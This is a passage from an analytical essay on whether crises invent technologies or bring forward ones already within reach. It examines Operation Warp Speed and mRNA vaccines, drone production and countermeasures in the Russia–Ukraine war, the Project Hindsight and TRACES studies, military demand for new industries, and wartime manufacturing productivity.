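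Operation Warp Speed met its schedule for the first doses but fell far short on quantity. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, the former drug executive who helped lead the program, had predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020. Companies had released 63.7 million by January 31, 2021.

Many doses also went unused at first. By mid-January, 31 million had reached the states but health workers had given only 12 million, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*. Warp Speed had shipped doses to the places the states chose and left the injections to the states. Slaoui later thought this division of work was right but that the states perhaps should have had more help.

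### How much credit Warp Speed deserves

The program contributed relatively little to the first authorized vaccine. Pfizer ran its own trial and took no U.S. government money for development, although BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government. In BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021), Slaoui described the relationship with Pfizer as "arm's length" and said the program's main contribution was a financial incentive to take the risk. Pfizer signed its purchase contract only five days before its large trial began, with preparations already well advanced. It also had other likely customers, including Britain and the European Union.

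Moderna depended much more on the government. NIH helped design its vaccine and ran its first trial, and federal agencies later paid for most of its large trial. Warp Speed's staff ordered raw materials for Moderna and brought in equipment from abroad. Without this help, the company would almost certainly have taken longer and made fewer doses. Its vaccine made up about two fifths of the doses Americans received in the first half of 2021.

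Some of the government's help came before Operation Warp Speed. A federal agency promised Moderna up to $483 million in April 2020. Moderna and BioNTech had also both begun testing their vaccines in people before the program was announced. CIDRAP's *35 years of US investment in research* quotes Lalani and colleagues' view that Pfizer and BioNTech could not have developed their vaccine without licensing technologies from earlier US-funded research.

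Other countries were almost as fast. Britain authorized the AstraZeneca vaccine, which Oxford University had designed, on December 30, 2020. Within days, China and India authorized vaccines made from killed virus, a much older method. All these developers benefited from the same urgency and high infection rates, and several won authorization without Warp Speed.

Operation Warp Speed probably brought forward the first American vaccine by a few weeks at most. Its larger achievement was to increase the number of doses available in 2021. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) asks how far the differences between the American efforts in those two crises reflect a more mature system of innovation. In 1940 the government had to organize much of the research itself. By 2020 large companies already had laboratories, factories and experience with trials, and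 mainly needed someone to bear the risk of moving so quickly.

### Lives saved and the value of earlier doses

Lalani and colleagues cite estimates that COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year, including 1.1 million in the United States. Such estimates depend on a model of how the epidemic would have spread without vaccines. John Ioannidis and colleagues, who assumed that the virus was less deadly, estimated in 2025 that vaccines saved about 2.5 million lives through 2024. Both estimates imply a very large benefit, but its size remains uncertain because they differ by a factor of about eight.

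On the higher estimate, vaccines saved an average of about 90,000 American lives a month. Delaying the whole campaign by a month might have caused roughly that many additional deaths, and even an eighth of that number would be more than 10,000.

More factories would also have made doses available sooner. Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2021 that capacity to vaccinate another billion people a year would be worth roughly $580 to $990 per person. The American government paid $39 for two doses of Pfizer's vaccine under its first contract. By that estimate, governments spent far too little on factories, even though they spent more than usual.

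### The plan for vaccines in 100 days

In 2021 G7 leaders endorsed the 100 Days Mission. Its goal is to make safe and effective vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat, according to CEPI (2026), an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. COVID-19 vaccines took more than three times as long. Moderna's first volunteer received an injection on day 65, and a trial with two doses four weeks apart and two months of observation cannot fit into the remaining 35 days. To meet the goal, regulators would have to authorize the first use of a vaccine based on antibody levels and experience with similar vaccines, and collect proof of protection afterward.

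Most of the work would have to come before the epidemic. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* recommends developing vaccines against a sample virus from each family that infects people, because the MERS research saved so much time in 2020. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* stresses that developers also have to perfect their production methods between pandemics. Slaoui told BioCentury that an idle reserve factory would be useless because it would lack trained staff and a tested process, and suggested using such plants to make vaccines against likely threats.

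An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested these preparations in 2026. No licensed vaccine existed for the species involved, Bundibugyo. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, report that CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. By late August it was funding five candidates that used different technologies, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026).

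The first volunteers received a vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. In 2020 this step took 76 days from China's report of the first cases on December 31, 2019, so five years of preparation had not shortened it. By mid-September the outbreak had more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026), and there was still no licensed vaccine.

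### American mRNA funding after the pandemic

Warp Speed left no permanent program for the next epidemic. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticizes it as temporary, reactive and specific to COVID-19. In 2025 the American government began cutting funding for mRNA vaccines. In May it revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, as The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* reports. In August the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million and ruled out new ones in the agency that had funded them. Other uses of mRNA, such as cancer treatment, were not affected.

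Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections". Protection against mild infection does fade within months, especially as the virus changes. But protection against severe disease lasts longer, and all 30 severe cases in Moderna's original trial were in the placebo group. His department said it would favor whole-virus vaccines instead. The same mutations affect those vaccines, which usually take longer to update, so the decision will probably slow the US response to another pandemic.

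Private development of mRNA vaccines continued. Early in 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, objecting to the older vaccine the company had used for comparison, but it reversed itself a week later. Its advisers backed the vaccine unanimously in June (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In August the FDA approved it for people aged 50 and over, though approval for the older members of this group still depends on further evidence (CIDRAP, *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*). Manufacturers can make mRNA vaccines faster than traditional flu vaccines, so they may be able to match each winter's strains more closely.

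### Three dates and two speedups

The dates differ for COVID-19 vaccines and for mRNA vaccines in general:

| | First demonstration | Start of full-scale program | First use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | November 2020 (trial results) | May 2020 | January 2021 |
| mRNA vaccines | 1993 (in mice) | May 2020 | January 2021 |

COVID-19 vaccines arrived at least three years sooner than at the pace of the mumps vaccine, and about nine years sooner than at the usual pace. The pandemic probably sped up mRNA vaccines in general by three to seven years. The first human trial of an mRNA vaccine, against rabies, began in 2013, so a typical ten-year path would have led to a licensed product in 2023 or later. Moderna's first vaccine against another disease, RSV, won American approval in 2024, by which time the company had gained money and experience from COVID-19.

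## Drones in the Russia–Ukraine war, 2022–2026

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian armed forces had at most a few dozen Bayraktar TB2s, Turkish drones the size of a light aircraft that drop guided bombs. Ukrainian soldiers also flew hobby quadcopters, many donated by volunteers, to watch enemy positions and drop grenades. By 2026 both countries were making small attack drones by the million and still changing the designs every few months.

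Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the camera's view and steers the drone into the target. Hobbyists had raced similar machines for about ten years. The other main type is the long-range attack drone, which flies to a preset location hundreds of miles away and explodes. Russia began buying one such model, the propeller-driven Shahed, from Iran in 2022 and later built its own version in the Russian region of Tatarstan.

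### Output in the millions

In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million drones the following year. Many people doubted it, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026) recalls in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. Later figures are far higher:

| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No reliable total | About 140,000 |
| 2024 | Nearly 2 million | More than 1.5 million |
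| 2025 | 4.5 million FPVs planned | About 4 million FPVs |
| 2026 | Estimates from 5 million to 10 million | More than 7 million FPVs planned |

The Russian figures for 2023 and 2024 come from President Vladimir Putin. Those for 2025 and 2026 come from Ukraine's General Staff, as reported in РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. Ukraine has reasons to stress the threat, but Russian officials describe similar growth. Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes a deputy defense minister saying so.

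Estimates of Ukraine's own drone output in 2026 differ by a factor of two, and 5 million is the safest minimum. In July Zelensky put it at 10 million a year. A day later NATO's deputy commander in Europe, Johnny Stringer, expected more than 5 million, according to *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how* (Novelly, 2026). Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, told РБК-Україна in November that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPVs alone. Zelensky may have meant the rate factories had reached by summer, which would be higher than the average for the year.

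The defense ministry's purchases are a poor guide to Ukraine's drone production. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries to the ministry's purchasing agency had grown to almost 3.7 times their 2025 level. That is an increase of almost 270%, not the 370% in the title, and it covers only one buyer. According to h.ua's *Міноборони* (2026), the figure also includes only first-person-view (FPV) drones.

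The two countries are also close in long-range drone production. Ukraine makes about 300 a day, or 110,000 a year, and wants to reach 1,000 a day (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026). Ukrainian intelligence says Russia ordered more than 100,000 in 2026 to exhaust Ukraine's air defenses (Katola, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, 2026). *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) cites leaked Russian documents that imply a much lower figure. A planned carbon fiber plant would add 28,000 drone bodies a year and raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78%, so the starting output was about 36,000 a year. The order of more than 100,000 probably includes decoys and other cheap types.

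### Jamming and the responses to it

An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link to its pilot. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies until the drone can no longer pick out the pilot's signal. Because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, a jammer next to the target has a great advantage at the end of the flight. If the pilot is 10 kilometers from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 meters away, the jammer's signal at the drone is stronger by a factor of

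(10,000 / 100)² = 10,000

Jamming tended to make pilots lose control of their drones just before impact. Pilots first responded by switching to frequencies that the jammers did not cover. The other side then examined captured drones and built jammers for the new frequencies. Both changes were cheap, so neither side kept an advantage for long.

Optical fiber offered a more lasting solution to jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass fiber as it flies, and the pilot's commands travel through it, so jammers cannot block them. The fiber adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees. Russia was the first to use such drones in large numbers, in 2024, and Ukraine followed.

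Software can also guide a drone that has lost its signal. The pilot selects a target while the link still works, and a small computer on the drone then tracks the target and steers toward it.

Interceptor drones reduce the cost of air defense. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million and a Shahed tens of thousands of dollars, so Ukraine could not afford to fire Patriots at hundreds of Shaheds a night. Ukrainian companies developed small, fast drones that chase and destroy the Shaheds. A Ukrainian charity that buys these interceptors puts their price at under $2,000 each.

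By September 2026 Ukraine was shooting down more than 90% of ordinary Shahed drones but only about 55% of a faster, jet-powered version, according to figures from Zelensky in Fratsyvir's *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (2026). Russia launched more than 2,730 jet-powered drones that month. At the 55% interception rate, about 1,230 of them got through, compared with about 270 if the rate had been 90%. In some attacks on Kyiv, two thirds of the drones had jet engines.

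Ukraine began testing new interceptors in combat. Meanwhile, it asked its allies for air-to-air and shoulder-fired missiles, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *36th Ramstein-format meeting* (2026). Against the newest Russian drones, it was again relying partly on the expensive weapons that the interceptors had been meant to replace.

### Why the changes came so quickly

Ukrainian soldiers talk directly to the people who make their drones. A pilot who loses drones to a new jammer can tell the engineer the same day, and the engineer can send a modified version to try. American scientists in the Second World War had to cross an ocean to talk to soldiers this way, but most Ukrainian workshops are within a day's drive of the front.

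*Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that many of the new designs came from small teams. Hundreds of companies are pursuing parallel paths to solve the same problem. The conditions Richard Nelson set out in 1959 for this approach fit unusually well, since a prototype costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and nobody knows in advance which design will get past the next jammer. A drone crew can also learn in an afternoon whether a new radio works.

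Ukraine's government also made it easier to sell to the army. In 2023 it lifted import taxes on drones and their parts and let manufacturers earn a profit of up to 25%. Some units can earn points for video-confirmed strikes and exchange the points for equipment. On DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace that opened in 2025, units choose what they want and the state pays. Укрінформ's *Військо від початку року отримало понад мільйон дронів та іншої техніки* (2026) reports that the marketplace delivered 1,001,782 items between January and September 2026, nearly all of them apparently drones. The marketplace listed products from 300 Ukrainian companies, and delivery took eight days on average.

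The marketplace still handles a minority of purchases. Its deliveries up to September were worth 71 billion hryvnias. The same agency signed drone contracts worth 334 billion in the first half of the year alone, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Для війська за пів року законтрактовано БПЛА на 333,6 млрд грн* (2026). Large contracts give manufacturers the predictable orders that, as Defense Minister Yevhen Khmara points out, they need to plan production and buy parts. But a large order commits the army to a design that the enemy may learn to defeat before the last drone arrives, so it makes sense to use both methods.

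Cheap civilian parts saved the most time. Factories, most of them in China, were already making small motors, cameras, batteries and radio equipment for hobbyists and consumer electronics, so Ukraine could start assembling drones without first building an industry to supply the parts. By contrast, when the United States lost its supply of natural rubber in 1942, it had to build new plants for nearly every step of making synthetic rubber.

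### AI guidance in use and in prospect

Ukraine built much of its guidance software from publicly available AI models, which it trained further on its own battlefield data. The CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar wrote that drones with such systems often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). If every attempt has the same chance of success, the midpoints of these ranges imply that the hit rate rises from about 12% to about 67%, so one guided drone hits as many targets on average as five or six ordinary ones.

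Judging by the army's purchases, the benefit seems to have been smaller or less dependable in practice. Ukraine fielded only about 10,000 AI-enabled drones in 2024 out of nearly 2 million, or half a percent, according to Bondar's figures as quoted by Prometheus Root. A device that did the work of five ordinary drones everywhere would have been worth buying in much larger numbers.

Reports from the front help explain the low share. CEPA, another Washington institute, reports that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to check what it finds. While commanders waited for improvements, simpler fiber-optic drones dominated the battlefield. According to The Strategist, many manufacturers had rushed out AI targeting systems, and not all of them worked. It quotes Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a guidance-module company, on the need for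 standard tests to compare the systems.

The systems are also less autonomous than the phrase "AI drone" suggests. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI helped recognize targets, follow them and navigate the last stretch of a flight, but typically did not find, choose and attack a target by itself. Bondar told Nover in 2025 that Ukraine had no "killer robots" at the front yet (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

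AI guidance was in regular use by the fall of 2026. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both armies fly drones with AI. Her *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (2026) describes a supplier of image recognition for FPVs that made its money from cameras for watching pets. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Ukrainian soldier told Мартищенко that the software can spot a target a kilometer away that the pilot cannot see. The article's title, "Found it, hit it. No operator anymore" in English, suggests that some systems now do more than CSIS described.

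No good public count exists of how many drones made in 2026 have guidance software. Zelensky's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 is a forecast. Most of the guidance software has to run on a small, cheap computer, so its progress is weak evidence about whether war would speed up the development of frontier AI models.

### Copying, imports and short-lived designs

Russia has often been slower than Ukraine to try new ideas but quick to spread those that work. It turned an Iranian drone into a mass-produced Russian one and used fiber-optic drones at scale before Ukraine did. In 2024 it set up Rubicon, an elite drone unit that trains other units in its methods. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines the government policies, training and partnerships behind this effort. Bondar estimates that up to 80% of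 Russian fire missions now involve unmanned systems. Ukraine's many small companies gave it an early lead in FPVs, but the output figures suggest that Russia had nearly caught up by 2025.

Russia and Ukraine both depend on Chinese parts for their drones. The Chinese company DJI, which makes most of the world's hobby drones, stopped selling to both countries in April 2022, and the Chinese government began restricting drone exports in 2023. Drones and parts kept arriving through other sellers. Ukrainian companies now make more parts, but China produces about 90% of the strong magnets that small electric motors need. If China enforced its restrictions strictly against one side, that side's drone production could fall within months.

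Money is another limit for Ukraine. In September 2026, its defense ministry reported a funding gap of €23 billion. A month later, according to Powers, €15.4 billion of the EU defense support available to Ukraine by the end of the year was still unused. Part of the problem was therefore the delay in getting approved money to manufacturers.

Drones have made it hard for either side to advance. Firsov says Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30 to 50 soldiers to between two and four, because drones can catch almost anyone who moves in the open. This helps Ukraine hold its lines, but Russian drones make it just as hard for Ukrainian troops to advance. Both sides adapt every few months, so much of their effort goes into keeping up with each other. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes* that Ukraine was planning in November 2026 to double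 its drone supplies. Билык (2026) reported in *20 миллионов дронов* that the EU's defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, had warned that Russia planned to use 20 million drones in 2027.

### How much the war invented

Almost every component of these drones existed before 2022. Islamic State fighters in Iraq dropped grenades from hobby drones in 2016. Armies had steered antitank missiles through wires since the 1950s, and the American Javelin missile, in service since 1996, follows the image of its target without help from the soldier who fired it. The war produced drones with similar abilities in huge numbers, for hundreds or thousands of dollars each. Cheap interceptors come closest to being an invention, since few armies had seen a need for them before the Shahed raids.

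| | First demonstration | Start of full-scale program | First use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | 2016 (Iraq) | December 2023 (Ukraine's million-drone plan) | 2024 |
| Interceptors against Shaheds | 2024 | Mid-2025 | 2026 |

The war probably brought the mass use of small attack drones forward by five to ten years. Armies had known about the idea since 2016 but had done little with it. A new weapon often takes about ten years to get through ordinary military purchasing, so a program that began in 2022 would have delivered around 2032. The United States, which was at peace and had far more money, announced the Replicator program in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, but had only hundreds by the deadline. But no army at peace uses up millions of drones a year, so production on the present scale might not have come until another large war.

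## Do crises invent technologies or bring forward ones already within reach?

Most of the science behind the crash programs predated the crises. Hahn and Strassmann found evidence of fission nine months before the war in Europe began, Fleming noticed penicillin in 1928, and Karikó and Weissman worked out how to keep mRNA from causing inflammation fifteen years before COVID-19. In that sense, crises mostly bring technologies forward. But the engineers in these programs also solved thousands of new problems, and people have argued since 1945 about how much the crises contributed.

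### Living off earlier science

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run American war research, thought it had mainly applied what scientists already knew. In July 1945 Bush sent the president a report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which treated basic research as a kind of capital. The war had drawn on this capital and had stopped much of the work that would renew it. Bush estimated that it had also cost the country about 150,000 graduates in science and engineering. (Knowledge does not run out when people use it, but the supply of known effects that nobody has yet turned into a device can run low.)

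Bush wanted the government to pay for basic research. He warned that a nation relying on others for it would be "slow in its industrial progress and weak in its competitive position", a passage the National Science Foundation still quotes (NSF 2023). Gross and Sampat describe his report as presenting a linear path from basic research to technology to products, with the applied work left to industry. This was an odd lesson to take from OSRD, whose own work was almost entirely applied. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted the government to support applied research too, and to spread the money more widely.

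The wartime cases support only part of Bush's argument. Somebody had to do the basic research years in advance, but not necessarily the country that needed the result. The magnetron, penicillin and the first sound reasoning about a uranium-235 bomb came to the United States from Britain, and Buna-S came from Germany. American factories then made all of them, or something based on them, faster than the countries that had started the work. Depending on foreign science is dangerous because access can end just when a country needs it, as when I.G. Farben refused to explain its rubber plants in 1940.

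### Two attempts to trace inventions to their sources

In the 1960s two federal agencies tried to answer this question by counting. The Pentagon's study was *Project Hindsight* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Teams of specialists searched 20 weapons and other military systems, such as the Lance missile, for science and technology that each system's predecessor had not used. They traced each advance back to one or more "events", meaning a new idea and the work that tested it. They found 710 events, but each team had only about three months and none felt it had found them all.

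*Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 summary in *Science*, found that fewer than one in ten of the events behind new weapons were scientific research and the rest were engineering. Only about 0.3% of the events came from research with no practical aim. The paper stressed that a better weapon usually combined many innovations. Only 10% of these had existed when engineers designed the earlier weapon.

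Hindsight angered scientists, and AIP's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that federal officials also thought it had no direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general. The National Science Foundation, which pays for such research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covered five innovations: the video tape recorder, the birth control pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ceramics called ferrites, and a laboratory method for trapping molecules in frozen gas. About 70% of the events it identified were "nonmission" research, done without regard to any use, about 20% were research aimed at a particular use, and 10% were development.

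Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight covered weapons mostly from the 1950s and early 1960s but left out everything before 1945. TRACES went back to the 1850s. It traced ferrites, which stored data in early computers, back to work on crystals in 1895.

The figures in TRACES allow an estimate of the effect. Twenty years before an innovation appeared, 70% of its nonmission events had already happened, but only 38% of the events from research aimed at a use had. Out of 100 events, a study that looked back twenty years would therefore find 21 of the 70 nonmission events and about 12 of the 20 from research aimed at a use. If it also found all 10 development events, nonmission research would make up 21 of the 43 events, or about half. Looking back ten years would reduce the share to 37%.

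That is still far from 0.3%, so the time limit cannot fully explain the difference. Hindsight studied improved versions of existing weapons, while TRACES picked new kinds of invention, which were therefore closer to their scientific origins. Hindsight also left out any knowledge already used in the older weapon, which excluded most of physics. And it counted every event equally, so the transistor counted the same as a better fuse. Its final report acknowledged that people who knew nothing of quantum mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor while looking for a smaller amplifier. According to the report, undirected research sometimes took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine for basic research on an assigned problem.

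A less famous result of Hindsight matters more for crash programs. Officials had approved at least three of the systems, including Lance, after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge was in hand. About 41% of the events behind Lance, and 60% of those behind the Minuteman II missile, happened after development had started. So Bush and Conant were right that a hurried program has to rely on old science, but a program based on "existing knowledge" can still have half of its engineering left to invent.

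### Did new industries need a military buyer?

The economist Vernon Ruttan made the strongest case for military demand in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), which examines six American technologies used across the economy: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space systems. In each case, he found that the armed forces or a related agency had paid for research, bought early products, or both.

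Semiconductors are his best example. Bell Laboratories built the first transistor in 1947 without a military order, but by 1953 the Army was paying for about half of the company's transistor development. The Army also helped several companies build factories. As late as 1960, defense and related buyers took almost 80% of all semiconductors sold. Boeing doubted that it could sell enough jet airliners to recover the cost of designing one, until the Air Force ordered a jet tanker to refuel its bombers. Boeing developed the 707 airliner from that work.

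One reply is that simultaneous inventions show no single sponsor was essential. Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, a review of Ruttan's book, notes that both inventors of the jet engine, Whittle and von Ohain, started with their own resources, and that the British Air Ministry at first judged Whittle's proposal too radical. The airplane is an even better example. In 1898 the US War Department gave Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build a flying machine. The machine crashed in 1903, and the Wright brothers flew that December with their own money. If Langley had succeeded, Nintil observes, people could easily have credited the government with inventing the airplane. Engineers at two American companies independently invented the integrated circuit in the late 1950s. Donald Davies, at a civilian laboratory in Britain, worked out the internet's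 method of sending data in small packets separately from the American military researchers.

Ruttan writes in his paper's abstract that without military support these industries would have been "substantially delayed", which is a claim about timing, so this reply answers a claim that he mostly did not make. His evidence concerns the expensive years between a working device and a product that ordinary customers can afford. Even if two people invent the same chip, it still needs early buyers willing to pay a hundred times its later price.

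A simple calculation suggests that such a delay would probably have lasted several years. Suppose the price of a semiconductor falls by a fifth every time the total number made doubles, and military buyers had always taken 80% of sales. Without them, companies would have made one fifth as many, which is about 2.3 fewer doublings, and the price would have been about 1.7 times as high. If the total number made was doubling every year, civilian buyers alone would have brought the price down to the same level about 2.3 years later. The true delay would have been longer, because higher prices would also have put off some civilian customers, but several years is still closer to most of the wartime speedups than to having no computer industry at all.

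Ruttan made a stronger claim about the internet. He thought only ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was ready to pay for it. That is hard to test, because he studied only the United States. A *Review article* in *The Economics of Peace and Security Journal* judged his research too casual to support his conclusions. His own paper also includes genetic engineering as an exception. Universities, foundations and civilian agencies supported the biology behind it for decades, and when the armed forces became interested, they had to go to civilian laboratories. Military buyers' choices also did not always serve civilians well. The Navy's decision in 1950 to develop a water-cooled reactor for submarines led to the standard American nuclear power plant, and by the mid-1960s experiments with other designs had largely ended.

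Ruttan also doubted that private companies would produce the next technology of this kind. Companies have since paid for most of the development of modern AI, although military agencies supported much of the early research.

### Ammonia and cotton

Two earlier shortages help to separate invention from expansion, because in both the state of the technology beforehand is well known.

Before the First World War, Germany depended on nitrate from Chile for explosives and fertilizer. The British blockade cut off this supply in 1914. Fritz Haber had already made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in his laboratory in 1909, and Carl Bosch's engineers at the chemical company BASF had opened a factory at Oppau in September 1913. To supply explosives makers, BASF also had to convert the ammonia to nitric acid. Chemists already knew how to do this, and Wilhelm Ostwald had patented a version with a platinum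 catalyst in 1902. BASF found a cheaper catalyst and was supplying nitrate in quantity by May 1915. A much larger ammonia plant at Leuna started up in April 1917, less than a year after construction began.

The blockade therefore greatly enlarged an industry that was a year old. Farmers wanted fertilizer anyway, so BASF would have expanded in peacetime, though surely not as fast. The American attempt to copy the process shows how much BASF's prewar work mattered. In 1918 the US Army built an ammonia plant at Sheffield, Alabama, using a variation on Haber's method, but it never worked properly. The Army had money, urgency and published chemistry, but not the years of practice Bosch's team had in containing hot hydrogen at high pressure.

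Cotton gives more support to the view that crises cause invention. During the American Civil War, the Union blockade of the South deprived British mills of their main raw material. They turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibers, so machines built for American cotton handled it badly. The economist Walker Hanlon examined British patents from the period and found a burst of inventions for preparing Indian cotton. He also found that the price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell at first, as expected when its relative supply grew, but then recovered to the prewar level as the new machines made Indian cotton more useful.

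Hanlon's result is good evidence that a shortage can change what people invent, even without a government program. But most of these inventions improved familiar kinds of machine, in an industry with many skilled mechanics. The study is also stronger evidence about the direction of invention than about its total amount, because a mechanic who spent 1862 improving a cotton cleaner could not spend that time on other inventions.

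### Productivity in American factories

Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, argues that American industry became less productive over the war years, although many economists assumed the opposite. He estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing, or output per combined unit of labor and capital, fell by 1.40% a year between 1941 and 1948, after growing by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941. He compares 1941 with 1948 because both were essentially peacetime years. Barely 5% of the war's military spending had taken place by December 1941, and factories in both years mostly made goods that people chose to buy.

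The calculation subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labor growth

Capital grew by 6.75% a year. Output per hour hardly grew, so output and hours must have risen at about the same rate, which his figures imply was roughly 2.1%. Total factor productivity growth was therefore 2.1 − 0.3 × 6.75 − 0.7 × 2.1, or about −1.4% a year. Over seven years productivity fell by about 9%, whereas at its earlier pace it would have risen by 24%.

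The result depends heavily on the capital figures, which include government war plants that may have been of little use in 1948. According to Field's figures, these plants added 8% to manufacturing capital in 1941 and 32% in 1948. As a rough check, leaving them out completely lowers capital growth by about 2.9 percentage points a year, and productivity then falls by about 0.5% a year instead of 1.4%. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but a productivity boom seems unlikely.

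The wartime years look worse. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that productivity fell 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. He blames the sudden change in what factories made, hoarding and stoppages caused by shortages, and the loss of supplies such as natural rubber. Wartime figures are less reliable because nobody knows the true value of goods like bombers, which the government had to buy.

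*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found that productivity rose during the same war, using monthly reports that aircraft makers sent to the Army on 61 plants and 83 models. Plants with more experience needed fewer hours per plane, which older studies attributed to learning. But officials gave more orders to plants that were already efficient, and Ilzetzki found that the plants with the most accumulated output had been more efficient months earlier.

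He therefore needed changes in orders that had nothing to do with a plant's efficiency. For each plant and model, he used the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. If the Army wanted more bombers because of the way the war was going, orders rose at every bomber plant, however efficient it was. He found that 1% more demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. If that ratio holds for large changes, doubling a plant's orders made it about 26% more productive. The gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants that had been using their buildings and workers most intensively at the start of the war. These plants could not just add a shift, so they moved from near-handmade construction to production lines, sent work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. Ilzetzki's 2024 published article keeps these main conclusions.

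Field and Ilzetzki can both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a factory has made the same peacetime product for years and then switches to bombers, each worth four units of the old product:

| | Hours per item | Value in units of the old product | Hours per unit of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old product, 1941 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| First bombers | 100,000 | 4 | 25,000 |
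| Bombers two years later | 50,000 | 4 | 12,500 |

Productivity doubles on the bomber line, which is the kind of gain Ilzetzki measures, but the factory as a whole is still less productive than in 1941. When the war ends, the factory stops making bombers, and much of what its workers learned about them becomes useless. Whether overall productivity rises also depends on the value assigned to a bomber. If a bomber counted as six units of the old product, the last line of the table would show 8,333 hours, a gain over 1941. Field gives the real example of the B-29, which cost about three times as much as the B-24, with no market price to show whether it was three times as good.

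Ilzetzki's method compares some plants with others, so it cannot show how much the whole industry improved. But plants that built many aircraft under heavy strain patented more in the ten years after the war. This suggests that some of the learning lasted, which is a difficulty for Field's argument.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, still doubts Field's account. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he argued that the war was a major cause of the country's leap in productivity. In his view, companies learned better methods under the pressure to produce, the government paid for a vast amount of new machinery, and output per worker stayed high after military orders stopped. Gordon studied the whole economy over several decades, so a weak seven years in manufacturing does not refute him. But the learning he describes took place mainly in factories, where Field finds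 a decline. Field's narrower point, that the war interrupted productivity growth in manufacturing as a whole, seems sound.

### Places that grew and patents kept secret

The war may have had more lasting effects through research than through production. Gross and Sampat find that places with many OSRD contracts kept producing more inventions for decades, and that new companies and jobs followed. The best-known examples are the Boston area and what became Silicon Valley. This probably happened because engineers and companies move to where others in their field already work. Later government funding does not seem to explain it, because the effect was no stronger where the government paid for more of the postwar patents.

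The space race had narrower effects. Kantor and Whalley found that it enlarged the space industries in places that already had the right skills, but that productivity there rose little and the gains did not spread to other local industries. The difference may be that OSRD mostly bought research, often in fields that barely existed, while NASA mostly bought hardware from established companies. But some of Boston's growth could have been drawn away from other cities, so comparing places shows where the war moved American invention more clearly than how much it raised the national total.

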